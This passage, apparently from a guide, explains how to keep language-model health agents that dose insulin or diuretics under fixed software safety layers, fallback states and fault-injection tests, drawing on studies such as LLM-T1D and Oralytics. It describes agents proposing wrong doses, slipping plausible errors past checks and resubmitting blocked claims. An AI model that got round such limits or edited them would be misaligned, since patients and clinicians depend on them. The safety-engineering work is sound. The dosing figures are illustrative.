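Errors that share a cause reach fewer patients but harm them far more. The next hourly decision may correct a single wrong dose, but twenty-four wrong doses in a row could put the patient in hospital. Such a run can begin when the agent loses a fact that every later decision needs, as happened when a language-model agent dosing a simulated patient lost track of a leaking pump site. The asthma and DKA results resemble the third pattern, since ChatGPT Health was wrong nearly every time on one symptom-only case and never on the other. A faulty model update would produce a fourth pattern, in which errors reach many patients on the same afternoon and the nurses have to deal with them all at once.

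An average error rate can't distinguish these patterns. A reviewer who draws 1,000 decisions at random from the month's log can expect to find about one serious error, whichever pattern holds. After finding one, the reviewer should read the decisions just before and after it, then look up other patients with the same condition, drugs or device.

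## Setting fixed limits on what the agent can do

An agent that orders twenty-four wrong insulin doses in a row does far less harm if a fixed limit in ordinary software blocks most of the insulin. A builder can set this limit without knowing why the model will go wrong, which helps because even careful testing finds only some of a model's failures.

### The model proposes and the code decides

In the usual design, the language model has no direct access to the pump or the prescription. It writes a proposal in a fixed format, such as "one extra 40 mg furosemide tablet today". A safety layer compares the proposal with the clinic's limits, then passes, reduces or rejects it. Only this layer has the credentials to send commands. It is fixed code that does not learn, so the same proposal in the same situation always gets the same result.

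A builder can accidentally weaken the separation between the model and the code that limits its doses. For example, the code might take the patient's insulin on board (insulin still active from earlier doses) from the model's proposal instead of the pump's record. If the model reports 0.5 units when the true figure is 2.5, the code will allow a larger dose than it should. The builder also has to stop the model from editing the limits, and has to check messages as well as device commands, because a cap on the pump doesn't prevent the agent from texting the patient to inject four units with a pen.

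*A Safety-Bounded SDC-to-MCP Gateway for Medical AI Agents* (Gerlach and Fischer, 2026) describes a prototype for hospital devices. The agent can read measurements and alarms and propose actions from a short approved list. Code checks each proposal's format, target device, requested value and the age of its data. Each proposal also includes an expiry time and a record of the device's state, and a clinician's approval fails if that state has since changed. The prototype does not send commands to any device, even after approval.

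In one example, the agent proposes setting a simulated ventilator to 45% oxygen, and the code accepts the setting because it falls within the allowed range of 21% (ordinary air) to 100% (pure oxygen). The check would stop a slip such as 450%, but not a setting within the range that was wrong for the patient. Gerlach and Fischer make no claim about whether accepted settings are clinically appropriate. To use the check to protect patients, a clinic would need a narrower range for each of them.

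### Four ways to divide the work

Builders can give the model more or less of the decision.

| Arrangement | What the model does | What the rest of the system does | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model behind a safety layer | Proposes any dose or message | Code passes, reduces or rejects it | A wrong proposal falls within the limits |
| Model with an approved list | Picks one option | Clinicians write the options beforehand | The model picks the wrong option |
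| Model as a filter | Allows or cancels an action | A reinforcement-learning algorithm picks the action | The model cancels a useful action or allows a bad one |
| Model as an explainer | Puts the decision into words | Rules make the decision | The rules don't suit the patient, or the wording misstates the decision |

With an approved list, a clinician can read everything the agent might do. The heart failure patient's list might contain a repeat weighing, a question about breathlessness, a reminder about her tablet and a call to the nurse. The list also needs an option for cases that fit none of the others, or the model will have to choose something unsuitable. The list controls what each option contains, but the model still chooses between them, and wrongly choosing "No care needed" from a list is as dangerous as saying it in its own words.

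Karine and Marlin (2025), in *Using LLMs to improve RL policies in personalized health adaptive interventions*, tested a language model as a filter for a reinforcement-learning algorithm that decides whether to send a walking prompt and which kind. The algorithm works from a few variables and can't read text, so it would keep prompting someone who had written "I twisted my ankle". The language model reads that note and either lets the prompt through or cancels it. It can't write a prompt of its own, so the researchers who designed the prompts still control their content.

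Llama 3 70B was 98% accurate at judging whether a person could walk, compared with 87% for the smaller Llama 3 8B and 86% for Gemma 2. All three models are now old. In simulation, the filter increased total steps most when people were often unable to walk. Part of this gain came from the simulator's assumption that people are more likely to abandon the app if it prompts them when they can't walk. A language model also wrote the simulated people's notes, and real notes may be less clear. Karine and Marlin's *Enhancing Adaptive Behavioral Interventions with LLM Inference from Participant-Described States* (2025) explains the simulated notes in more detail.

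A filter that can only cancel messages is suitable for walking prompts, because missing one does little harm. It would be dangerous for emergency alerts, because every mistaken cancellation would leave a sick patient without advice.

The most restrictive arrangement uses rules, rather than the language model, to make decisions. *Personal Care Utility* (Abbasian, Khatibi and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for type 2 diabetes. Rules determine whether the system sends an alert, an answer, a suggestion or nothing, and the language model then words any message in a style that suits the person. If glucose is at 54 mg/dL and falling, the system skips the model and sends fixed emergency text. The team has not reported a trial of this blueprint.

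*More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (2026) describes another approach, in which the model extracts facts from patient records and fixed code applies the clinical guideline to them. Identical facts always lead to the same decision, and a reviewer can trace each step. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 helped write the code, but people checked it and froze it before the evaluation. UpDoc's insulin tool divides the work in a similar way.

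The survey *Reinventing Clinical Dialogue* (2025) recommends using a separate tool instead of the model for any clinical task with a fixed formula. This is sound advice for insulin corrections and most diuretic protocols. Letting the model propose actions freely, with a safety layer to check them, is most attractive when nobody can list the right actions in advance, but that is also when a clinic will find it hardest to write good limits.

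### LLM-T1D, an insulin controller behind a safety layer

Sarkar (2026), in *Interpretable Language Model for Closed-Loop Type 1 Diabetes Control*, gives a language model the dose itself. People with type 1 diabetes make no insulin of their own, so an error in either direction can be dangerous. The system, LLM-T1D, began with a reinforcement-learning algorithm that had learned to dose simulated patients. Sarkar trained two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, to imitate its doses and explain them. A decision then goes through five steps:

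1. Code turns the past hour of glucose readings, insulin doses and any announced meals into a structured text prompt. One sample prompt gives a glucose of 195 mg/dL, a trend of "rising rapidly" and 2.5 units of insulin on board.
2. The model proposes a dose, with an explanation and an estimate of its own uncertainty.
3. The safety layer estimates insulin on board and applies a cap set for the patient. If the proposed dose would exceed the cap, the layer cuts it to whatever still fits.
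4. The layer blocks all insulin except the slow background supply when glucose is falling fast and is already near the low range. Sarkar's example is a fall of more than 2 mg/dL a minute from a level below 100.
5. A separate program compares the dose with the explanation. If the model proposes a large dose while writing that glucose is falling rapidly, the program discards the proposal, returns the pump to a preset background rate and alerts a person.

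With the example thresholds, the lockout can stay off when it is needed. Suppose the monitor reads 105 mg/dL and glucose is falling by 3 mg/dL a minute. The lockout stays off because 105 is above 100, but if the monitor is ten minutes behind, the true level is about 75. The lockout would also stay off at a steady reading of 72, so the layer needs another rule for glucose that is already low.

The contradiction check misses errors that are consistent across the model's output. One of Sarkar's sample cases has a current glucose of 165, a trend labelled "falling" and a history of 150, 130 and 200. In another sample, where glucose is rising, the history makes sense only with the newest reading first. If the same order applies here, the "falling" case runs 200, 130, 150, 165, which ends in a rise. The model gave no insulin and explained that glucose was dropping fast, an explanation that was rated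 "outstanding" in the human evaluation. The check would have found nothing because the dose, label and explanation all agreed. Labelling a fall as a rise would lead to an overdose. Code can calculate the trend from the readings and check the dose against it.

### Why the LLM-T1D results are weak evidence

The paper describes tests on ten adult and ten adolescent virtual patients in the UVA/Padova simulator, which the FDA accepts in place of animal trials for some insulin research. Each patient was simulated for 100 days, with 180 grams of carbohydrate a day. The conventional baseline was insulin treatment with typical errors in carbohydrate counting. It received 20 minutes' notice of each meal, while the other controllers received none. Time in range means time with glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL, and a catastrophic failure means glucose below 40 or above 600 mg/dL.

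| Controller | Told about meals | Adults, time in range | Adults, catastrophic failures | Adolescents, time in range | Adolescents, catastrophic failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional baseline | Yes | 69.8% | 0.35% | 70.2% | 0% |
| Reinforcement-learning algorithm | No | 69.1% | 2.79% | 63.7% | 4.93% |
| Qwen3 8B | No | 71.3% | 1.70% | 64.1% | 1.60% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | 73.5% | 1.60% | 64.3% | 1.48% |

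Sarkar stresses that Llama, without anyone counting carbohydrates, kept adults' glucose in range for longer than the baseline did. But Llama also failed catastrophically more than four times as often (1.6% against 0.35%). If these were rates per day, a patient could expect about six days a year with a catastrophic failure using Llama and about one using the baseline. Llama was at a disadvantage because it had to infer each meal from rising glucose, but the comparison is still the relevant one for a patient who is willing to announce meals.

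There are good reasons to doubt the figures themselves. A note under the paper's results table describes them as "synthesized from simulated clinical metrics" and cites *G2P2C* (Hettiarachchi, Malagutti and colleagues, 2024), another group's paper on the reinforcement-learning method that Sarkar built on, so it is unclear which numbers came from running LLM-T1D. Ten adults with 100 days each make 1,000 runs, so a failure rate per run should be a multiple of 0.1%. Rates such as 0.35% and 2.79% don't fit unless Sarkar counted failures in some other way.

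Sarkar also promises to report how often the safety layer intervened but never gives the figure, so readers can't tell whether the model dosed well or the layer kept correcting it. A test with the layer switched off, which is harmless in a simulator, would have shown which. The system failed less often than the original algorithm. Sarkar attributes this to a smoothing effect of turning doses into text, but the safety layer could equally explain it. Sarkar describes the work as a preclinical simulation that doesn't establish readiness for patients. The paper is more useful as a clear description of a design than as evidence that the design works.

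### A capped dose can still be the wrong dose

The sample prompt's figures show how little a cap establishes about a dose. Take the glucose of 195 mg/dL and the 2.5 units on board, and suppose that the patient's target is 110 and that one unit lowers his glucose by 50 mg/dL (his insulin sensitivity). These last two figures are invented. The standard correction formula is:

dose = (glucose − target) / sensitivity − insulin on board

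This gives (195 − 110)/50 − 2.5 = 1.7 − 2.5 = −0.8 units. A pump can't remove insulin from the body, so the right correction is zero.

Suppose the model proposes 3 units and the safety layer caps insulin on board at 4. The patient already has 2.5, so the layer lets through 1.5. The 4 units now acting could lower his glucose by 200 mg/dL, more than his current 195. The formula breaks down at such extremes, and his liver would release some sugar, but he would still be heading for a severe low even though the cap halved the mistaken dose.

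Suppose instead that he has just eaten 40 grams of carbohydrate without telling the system, and that he needs one unit for every 10 grams. The meal adds 4 units to the formula's dose, bringing it to 3.2, so the model's proposal of 3 was nearly right. The cap still allows only 1.5. That leaves him 1.7 units short, and his glucose settles near 195 instead of 110. The same reading, proposal and cap produce an overdose in one case and an underdose in the other.

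A cap that varies with glucose does better in the first case. The layer could limit his total active insulin to the amount that would leave his glucose at 70 or above, which is (195 − 70)/50 = 2.5 units. He already has that much active, so the layer would allow no more. But after the unannounced meal, this stricter cap would withhold all the insulin he needs. The right dose depends on whether he has eaten, which the layer has no record of. A language model can ask him, and the formula can then set the dose.

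### Forecasting the effect of a dose

Another way to improve on a fixed cap is to predict how each dose would change the patient's glucose. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026) compared this approach with fixed rules on simulated patients. The researchers trained eight dosing algorithms, none of them language models, on one patient from each group and tested them on nine others. For seven of the eight, time in range fell by 8 to 13 percentage points, even though training had included safety constraints.

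The team then added a check that overrode the algorithms at fixed levels of glucose and insulin on board. This often made glucose control worse than having no check. A large correction for high glucose would overshoot, the resulting low would trigger a recommendation to eat, and glucose would swing back up. A rule that looks sensible for a single decision can therefore do harm when its earlier effects trigger it again.

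The alternative forecast glucose up to two hours ahead for each likely dose and steered the algorithm away from doses predicted to take glucose below 80 mg/dL or too high. In simulated type 2 patients with pumps, it raised time in range by about 14 percentage points for the two algorithms that gained most. It did little for the weakest algorithm, which had few good doses to choose from.

Kwon and colleagues also prove a limited guarantee. If the forecast overestimates glucose by more than 10 mg/dL at most 5% of the time, and the check rejects every dose with a forecast below 80 mg/dL, then a permitted dose keeps true glucose at 70 mg/dL or above at least 95% of the time, because the 10 mg/dL margin covers the forecast error. At five doses a day, a 5% error rate could still mean an episode of low glucose every four days, so a clinic would need a much lower rate, measured on real patients.

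The tested check is also looser than the one in the proof. It makes risky doses less likely but doesn't forbid them, and it switches off between 60 and 80 mg/dL because it overreacted to noise there. Its forecast comes from a learned model and can be badly wrong after an unannounced meal or during acute stress. Such a check doesn't meet the definition of a safety layer, so a builder should keep fixed caps underneath it.

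### What a mathematical proof can guarantee

Singh, Basu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Glycemic Safety Tube* that their insulin controller keeps glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL indefinitely and never commands more than the pump's maximum rate. The controller contains no language model. It calls for no insulin action below 125 mg/dL, the middle of the range, and for steadily more as glucose approaches 180.

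The proof that glucose stays between 70 and 180 works by contradiction. Suppose glucose reaches 180 for the first time. It can't be falling at that moment. But at 180 the controller commands its maximum insulin action, and one condition of the theorem requires this to lower glucose faster than the largest permitted meal can raise it. Glucose must therefore be falling, which is a contradiction. At 70 the controller commands no insulin action, and another condition requires the body's natural recovery to outpace any insulin still acting, so glucose can't fall below 70.

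The theorem depends on these assumptions:

- Three quantities describe the body: glucose, insulin in the blood, and the delayed effect of that insulin.
- The patient's characteristics lie within known ranges.
- Meals add glucose no faster than a stated maximum, and no outside disturbance removes it.
- The controller's estimates of what it can't measure stay within fixed error bounds.
- Glucose and both insulin quantities start inside their permitted ranges.

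Exercise violates the assumption about disturbances because working muscles take up glucose. By the paper's figures, if a patient's usual level is 80 mg/dL and no extra insulin is acting, his glucose rises from 70 at only 0.28 mg/dL a minute. A brisk walk that lowered glucose by 1 mg/dL a minute would take him below the limit. In the three-quantity model, insulin also goes straight into the blood, whereas a real pump delivers it under the skin, where absorption takes time. Singh and colleagues leave this delay and the sensor's delay to future work.

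The proof requires error bounds that always hold, but the team sets them at three standard deviations. If the errors followed a normal distribution, about one estimate in 370 would fall outside these bounds, or roughly one every 31 hours with a reading every five minutes.

The conditions also limit how quickly the controller may change its demand for insulin action, because that action falls only as earlier insulin wears off. For the same patient, the leftover action at 70 mg/dL must stay below 0.28/70 = 0.004 per minute. Insulin action fades by 2.5% a minute in the model, so the demand may change by at most 0.025 × 0.004 = 0.0001 each minute. A meal that adds 3 mg/dL a minute requires a maximum demand of at least 3/180, or about 0.017, which would take 167 minutes to reach at that rate. If glucose rose from 125 to 180 in an hour, the conditions would not hold. The theorem therefore covers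 only slow rises, though the controller may handle faster ones well in practice.

In simulations with the three-quantity model, glucose stayed in range in all 300 runs with varied patients and meals. The team then tried the controller on a simulator that tracks 13 quantities. Six virtual patients who ate three meals a day spent an average of 6.6% of the time above 180, and none went below 70. That is good control, but all six patients' glucose crossed a limit that, according to the theorem, it can't cross.

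The proof applies only to the controller's own formula, so it would no longer hold if a language model altered these doses. Limits on what the device does are easier to guarantee than limits on the patient's glucose. A few lines of code can ensure that a pump never delivers more than 2 units in an hour, whatever the patient eats, provided that the code and the pump work as designed. Keeping glucose above 70 mg/dL also depends on the patient's body, which software can't control.

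### Errors that pass every check

A safety layer checks only the actions the agent proposes, so it can't catch an omission, such as the agent failing to suggest a call to the nurse. Builders can cover the most serious omissions with separate rules that run directly on the data, as Abbasian and colleagues do for severe low glucose. Such a rule could alert the heart failure nurse whenever a patient gains 2 kg in three days, whatever the agent concludes.

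A wrong diagnosis can also lead to a permitted action. If a patient is breathless because of pneumonia and the agent attributes it to excess fluid, an extra furosemide tablet is within every dose limit. In *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows*, Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) measured how often plausible errors get through. In October 2026, they ran six agents, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol, through simulated radiology paperwork. Of the 48 cases, 43 also had a second version with a misleading statement, such as a letter's claim that a collapsed lung was on the wrong side.

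| Safeguards | Runs with at least one serious error |
|---|---|
| Access permissions only | 19.4% |
| Permissions and 11 fixed rules | 16.7% |
| Permissions, rules and a second language model as checker | 13.2% |

The drop from the fixed rules alone was small enough to be due to chance. The rules could confirm that a cited document existed and was current, but not that its content was true. Agents had usually opened the misleading document before they made the error, and more than half of the false statements in those cases cited it as their source. In 41 of the 170 runs with a correct block, a serious error remained, sometimes because the agent removed only the blocked claim and resubmitted the rest. These agents wrote records and did not treat anyone, so the percentages don't carry over to dosing, but a dose limit would similarly allow a dose within its range even if the dose was based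 on a false record.

Small permitted actions can also add up. Suppose the clinic lets the agent add one furosemide tablet a day. If the agent does this for ten days, the patient takes ten extra tablets, even though each proposal was within the limit. A limit of three in any seven days would prevent this but still allow 12 in four weeks. The layer therefore needs to limit the total over several periods, and it could require a recent blood test before the next tablet. The totals must include what the nurse prescribed and what the patient took on her own.

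### When limits are too tight

A clinic that tightens every limit after a few bad doses get through may also block many safe proposals. Eminovic and colleagues found that 64% of the blocks from fixed rules were unnecessary, and 68% once they added the second model. One rule, which rejected any status claim that nobody had written a check for, caused half of the rules' unnecessary blocks. The agents still completed as many tasks as before because they could revise and resubmit within seconds, but a patient who needs insulin overnight has less time to wait for a blocked dose to be corrected. If a clinic with 300 patients received one proposal per patient each day and blocked a tenth of them, about 20 of the 30 daily blocks would be unnecessary at these rates. Nurses who see that many may start to override blocks out of habit.

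Blocking treatment can itself be dangerous. A person with type 1 diabetes who gets no insulin can develop ketoacidosis within hours, so a layer that can only reduce doses needs a minimum dose as well as a maximum. LLM-T1D's lockout allows for this by leaving the background insulin running. Similarly, a patient on furosemide could gain weight for a week while the layer rejects every dose increase.

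A clinic can estimate both kinds of error before it sets a limit. It can run the code on past records and count how many doses the limit would have stopped, then ask clinicians which of those doses were right. Suppose a cap of 4 units would have stopped 50 doses, 45 of them harmful, and a cap of 3 would have stopped 200, 55 of them harmful. The tighter cap prevents 10 more harmful doses and blocks 140 more good ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how bad the harmful doses were and on what the patient receives when a dose is blocked.

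## Writing the fallback rules

A patient is left without a decision when the safety layer blocks a dose, a sensor signal is lost or a server crashes. A fallback rule is a procedure that replaces the agent's normal decision when the data, the software or the agent's judgement is unreliable. The builder has to write these rules before release, because many faults will occur when nobody is on duty. Ghosh, Gullapalli and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health*, add that without such rules staff tend to improvise and leave no record, so nobody can later tell why a patient received a particular treatment.

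### What triggers a fallback

Ordinary code outside the model has to detect the fault, because a model that has failed may not report it. The limits in the table are examples.

| Trigger | How code detects it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or stale data | The newest reading is older than its limit | No glucose reading for 10 minutes, or no weight for two days |
| Failed check | A reading fails one of the sensor-data checks | A weight 14 kg above yesterday's |
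| Timeout | The model hasn't answered by the deadline | No proposal within 20 seconds |
| Malformed output | The proposal doesn't fit the required format | A dose without a unit |
| Refusal | The reply contains no permitted action | "I can't advise on insulin" |
| Changed model version | The version that came with the answer isn't the approved one | The provider has replaced the model overnight |
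| Repeated rejections | A counter reaches its limit | The safety layer rejects three proposals in an hour |
| Unreachable patient | No reply arrives by the deadline | No answer within two hours to a question about breathlessness |

A timeout can leave it unclear whether an action took place. Suppose the agent orders 1.5 units of insulin and the pump delivers them, but the confirmation gets lost. If the software resends the order, the patient receives 3 units. Each order therefore needs its own number so that the pump carries it out only once. Until the pump's record shows whether it delivered the dose, the safety layer should count the dose as delivered.

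Software can reasonably retry once after a timeout or a formatting error, but it should not keep rewording a request until the model stops refusing. If the model refuses 95% of the time, 20 independent attempts have about a 64% chance of producing at least one answer. That answer would have appeared because the software tried so many times, and it might well be wrong.

The version check should cover the sensors as well as the model. Ghosh and colleagues point out that the maker of a commercial wearable may change how the device counts steps without telling developers.

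### Why one default can't cover every action

If the agent fails just before a walking prompt, the software can skip the prompt and the patient loses little. Insulin delivery has no such harmless default. Suppose a man with type 1 diabetes has a pump that is preset to deliver 1 unit of background insulin an hour, and each unit lowers his glucose by 50 mg/dL. His monitor fails at bedtime, when his glucose is 130 mg/dL.

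If he spent the afternoon cycling, he may need only 0.6 units an hour tonight. Five hours at the preset rate would then give him 2 units too many, enough to lower his glucose by 100 mg/dL, to 30. If he needs the full rate and the pump stops, he will be 5 units short after five hours, enough to raise his glucose by 250 mg/dL, and he may develop ketoacidosis. Insulin takes time to act, so both figures overstate the change after five hours, but either mistake could put him in hospital. For a few hours, continuing at the preset rate is usually less risky than stopping the pump, because his clinic chose that rate to keep his glucose roughly steady when he isn't eating.

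The heart failure patient needs several fallbacks. If the agent is down, she should normally keep taking the furosemide dose her clinic prescribed. But that dose could dehydrate her if she has been vomiting, so the fixed message has to include a number to call in that case. If she writes that she is breathless at rest and the model times out, the software should send fixed emergency advice straight away. The builder can add a fallback to each action on the list the clinic has already graded.

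### The Oralytics trial

The best-documented fallback rules come from Oralytics, a phone app that prompts people at risk of dental disease to brush their teeth. It used reinforcement learning and no language model. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that 79 patients of dental clinics in Los Angeles enrolled in the trial, which ran from September 2023 to July 2024. Each took part for 70 days. The earlier *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues, 2024) lists 70 participants because the team wrote it during the trial.

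Participants used an electric toothbrush with built-in sensors. Twice a day, an hour before their usual brushing times, the algorithm decided whether to send a prompt. It based the decision on the time of day, recent brushing, the number of recent prompts and whether the person had opened the app the day before. Once a week it updated itself using all participants' data.

The team set three fallback rules:

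1. Every morning the system drew up a schedule for the next 70 days, and the phone fetched it when the participant opened the app. If no newer schedule arrived, the phone kept using the old one.
2. If the system couldn't build a schedule in the normal way, it chose at random, with a probability of 0.5 for each prompt.
3. If data were malformed or missing, the system stored what it had but did not learn from it.

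The 70-day schedule relied less on the participant's data the further ahead it went. Decisions for the first day used current data. For the following two weeks, the system used the latest brushing average and assumed that the participant had not opened the app, since that was the most likely reason they did not have a newer schedule. After that, every prompt had a 50% chance of being sent.

The team also graded faults by severity. Red faults harm participants' experience or make the trial's data less useful, for example by sending far too many prompts, and need immediate attention. Yellow faults stop the algorithm from learning or personalising, but are less urgent because a fallback is running. Green faults need a written record so that statisticians can allow for them later. Red and yellow faults triggered an automatic email to the engineers.

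The team used all three fallbacks during the trial.

| Fault | Days | Participants affected each day | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| The algorithm's service went down | 4 | 23 or 24 | The phone used its stored schedule |
| The service couldn't read its own database | 3 | 1, 1 and 5 | Random choice |
| The service couldn't get data on app use | 8 | 1 | No learning from those data |

These faults add up to 109 participant-days, about 2% of the 5,530 in the trial.

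One of the faults with app-use data came from a request limit. As more people joined, the algorithm's service sent more requests per minute than the main controller, the program that coordinated the system, would accept. The replies came back empty. An automatic check couldn't read them and alerted the engineers, who reorganised the requests.

In a different fault, the algorithm worked properly, but the main controller stopped waiting before it had collected everyone's schedule and sent some phones blank schedules with no prompts. Trial staff noticed on a dashboard that only a few participants had any prompts scheduled, and the engineers fixed the fault on the next business day. The stored schedule did not protect participants, because the blank one was now the latest. Most of every schedule consisted of random choices at 50%, so a genuine schedule with no prompts was practically impossible,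 and a check that rejected blank schedules could have stopped this fault.

Trella and colleagues graded the blank schedules green. Their framework is mainly about faults that the algorithm causes, and this one began outside the algorithm. But a health agent's faults should be graded by their effect on the patient, because a participant who gets no prompts is affected in the same way whichever program failed. The trial also had no fallback for an engineering error that saved seven participants' data incorrectly, and the researchers had to leave those people, 9% of the total, out of their analysis.

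### Which parts carry over to a language model

A health agent can also store a plan in advance, but the plan needs an expiry time that suits the treatment. A list of walking prompts might be usable for a week if the patient's condition hasn't changed. An insulin pump can store background rates for a day, but a correction dose calculated for 8 p.m. may be dangerous by 9 p.m.

The rule against learning from malformed data matters even if the model is never updated during use. Many agents keep written notes about the patient and read them before each decision. If the husband's 91 kg reading gets into those notes, it can distort the agent's advice for weeks after the software has rejected it. Doubtful data should stay out of the agent's memory but remain in the log. The log must also preserve the data the agent had at the time of each decision. Ghosh and colleagues describe a deployment of HeartSteps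 that used estimated step counts when data arrived late. The real counts later overwrote the estimates, so researchers could no longer reconstruct some of the decisions.

A fallback must also keep working when the main system fails. *Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) describes a failure in MiWaves, an app that aimed to reduce cannabis use among 122 people aged 18 to 25. If the MiWaves algorithm failed, the main controller was supposed to send prompts at random. But both programs ran on one machine, and when it ran short of memory, the algorithm crashed and the controller malfunctioned too. The team added memory and an automatic warning, which went off once before the trial ended. For a health agent, a small program on another machine, or on the pump itself, should check for a signal from the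 main system every minute and start the fallback when the signals stop.

MiWaves also shows that a fault's grade depends on the treatment. On the first day, the trial team removed some fraudulent participants, but the algorithm's list still included them, so some participants received decisions meant for other people. The team graded this fault yellow and fixed it within a day. If an insulin agent sent one patient's dose to another, the team would have to grade the fault red and fix it in far less than a day.

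Random choice is not a suitable fallback for drugs. It worked in Oralytics because sending a prompt and not sending one were both acceptable, and because a known probability kept the data useful for research. Suppose software chose at random, with equal probability, between no insulin and a 1-unit correction for the man whose glucose is 100 mg/dL. Half the time he would get the correction, and his glucose would fall towards 50 mg/dL. Trella and colleagues note that when actions can have side effects, as drugs can, the permitted actions should depend on the participant's current state.

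Switching to a second language model when the first fails can help during an outage, but the clinic would then be using a different agent, which needs its own tests and approval. The second model may also depend on the same provider or misread the same faulty record.

### Insulin pumps and the guidance on closed-loop devices

Commercial pumps that adjust insulin automatically already have a fallback for lost sensor data. After a set period without glucose readings, they stop adjusting and return to a background rate, usually one that the patient and clinic programmed. The period and other details vary by manufacturer and software version, so a builder needs the manual for the exact pump.

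Returning to a preset rate can itself cause trouble. Suppose the man has an infection and the agent has been giving him 1.8 units of insulin an hour to keep his glucose at 140. When the sensor fails, the pump goes back to 1 unit an hour, which is 0.8 units less than he needs. His steady glucose had hidden how much his need for insulin had risen. FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) warns of this kind of masking and recommends that devices show how much treatment they have been giving.

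The guidance covers devices that automatically adjust a treatment using measurements from the patient's body, including automated insulin delivery. It would apply to an agent that controls a pump, but not to one that only advises a patient to take a furosemide tablet. Its recommendations to manufacturers, which include discussing their designs and test plans with the agency, are not binding. Its only specific advice on machine learning is a few points on how manufacturers should describe such algorithms.

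For fallback modes, the FDA recommends that a device detect unsafe conditions and never obstruct a user who wants to take over. If the fallback relies on a person, the manufacturer should allow for that person's reaction time, training and access to the controls. In one example from the guidance, a device can continue a drug at a preset level after a sensor is disconnected. The device should tell the user why it changed mode, how much drug it has given, what the vital signs have been and how to fix the problem. Before it resumes automatic control, it should ask what treatment the user gave in the meantime.

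The FDA takes its definition of a fallback mode from IEC 60601-1-10, an international standard for these controllers, and refers manufacturers to the standard's clause on fallback modes. IEC's *Medical electrical equipment* (2020) lists blood glucose as something such a device might control and includes controllers based on neural networks. Under the 2020 amendment, the manufacturer must describe each mode of operation, and the device must be able to log its target, its output, the measurement it controls and any other patient measurement it uses. The IEC wants the manufacturer to base the log's detail and length on the hazards. For an insulin agent, that means keeping at least several hours of readings and doses from before each fallback, because insulin given earlier may still be acting.

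### Four states for an insulin agent

A builder can combine the triggers and fallbacks into a few states, each with fixed rules for entering and leaving it. This example is for the man with the preset rate of 1 unit an hour. The timers are illustrative, and a clinic would have to set its own.

| State | Starts when | What the pump does | What the patient is told | Returns to normal when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
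| Normal | Readings are less than 10 minutes old and pass all checks, and the model version is approved | Follows the agent's proposals within the safety layer's limits | Current glucose and insulin rate | – |
| Restricted | The model refuses, fails twice in a row, changes version or has three proposals rejected in an hour; or no sound reading arrives for 10 minutes | Gives the preset rate and no corrections; fixed code pauses insulin if sound readings show that glucose is low or nearly so | "Automatic corrections are off. Background insulin continues." | Readings are sound and the model gives three valid answers in a row; after a version change, the clinic must approve the new version |
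| Preset rate | No sound reading arrives for 20 minutes | Gives the preset rate, after a 30-minute pause if glucose was falling towards the low range | "No glucose readings since 02:10. Please do a finger-prick test." An alarm follows after an hour | Six sound readings arrive in a row, a finger-prick test agrees with the sensor, and he reports any food and insulin |
| Call for help | He doesn't answer an alarm within 15 minutes, the pump can't confirm delivery, or he has spent four hours at the preset rate | Keeps the preset rate if it can, or pauses for up to an hour if his last known glucose was low | A louder alarm, with the name of the person the software is calling | Someone confirms that he is safe and resets the system |

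The restricted state lets the system handle a failed model differently from a failed sensor. If the model fails but the readings are sound, fixed code can still respond to falling glucose, which is safer for the patient than a preset rate with no readings. A builder with an approved conventional controller could run it in this state instead of the fixed code. If the pump can't confirm delivery, the message should also tell the patient to check the pump and follow the clinic's plan for injecting insulin with a pen.

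When glucose is falling, the timers in the table are too slow. Suppose the last reading, at 02:10, was 104 mg/dL, falling by 1 mg/dL a minute. With a sensor delay of ten minutes, his true glucose was already about 94, so he has 24 minutes before it reaches 70. If he needs 15 minutes to wake, test and eat, the alarm has to sound within 9 minutes:

longest wait = (last reading − 70) / rate of fall − sensor delay − reaction time

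= (104 − 70)/1 − 10 − 15 = 9 minutes

The software should therefore sound the alarm when the 02:15 reading fails to arrive. If the last reading had been 110 mg/dL and falling by 2 mg/dL a minute, the result would be −5 minutes, so the alarm should have sounded while the sensor was still working. At a steady 180, the alarm can wait, and waking him after a single missed reading would only teach him to ignore it.

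The conditions for returning to normal are stricter than those for staying there, so that a weak signal that comes and goes every ten minutes doesn't switch the system back and forth all night. They also have to account for what the patient did himself while the readings were missing. Suppose he injected 3 units by pen at 03:00, and the readings return at 04:00 with a glucose of 220. The pump has no record of the pen dose. With a target of 110 and no recorded insulin on board, the correction formula gives (220 − 110)/50 = 2.2 units. If insulin fades evenly over four hours, 2.25 units of the pen dose are still acting, so he needs no correction. If he doesn't answer the question about food and insulin, the software can move to the restricted state and withhold corrections for four hours, by which time any dose he didn't report should have worn off.

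Under the IEC's standard, a device that only stops a sedative when the patient's oxygen falls is not a closed-loop controller, but it becomes one if it also restarts the drug when oxygen recovers. A builder who lets insulin resume automatically should test the restart as carefully as the original dosing.

### Testing the rules by causing faults

A team can test fallback rules by deliberately causing faults and checking the response, a method called fault injection. Ghosh and colleagues recommend feeding artificial data through the whole system before anyone uses it, then running a small pilot. They also advise keeping the test system strictly separate from the live one so that a half-finished change can't reach patients. For an insulin agent, the FDA guidance suggests connecting the real pump and software to a simulated patient, which can reveal hardware faults and delays that a purely simulated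 test would miss.

Several of the tests below come from things that went wrong in Oralytics and MiWaves.

| Fault the tester causes | Correct response |
|---|---|
| Stop the readings while glucose is falling | The alarm sounds within the calculated time |
| Send a blank plan in a valid format | The software rejects it and keeps the previous plan until it expires |
| Cut the connection after the pump delivers a dose but before it confirms | The pump doesn't deliver the dose again |
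| Swap two patients' identifiers | The safety layer blocks both orders |
| Use up the server's memory | A program on another machine starts the fallback |
| Change the phone's time zone | Doses and reminders stay at the right intervals |
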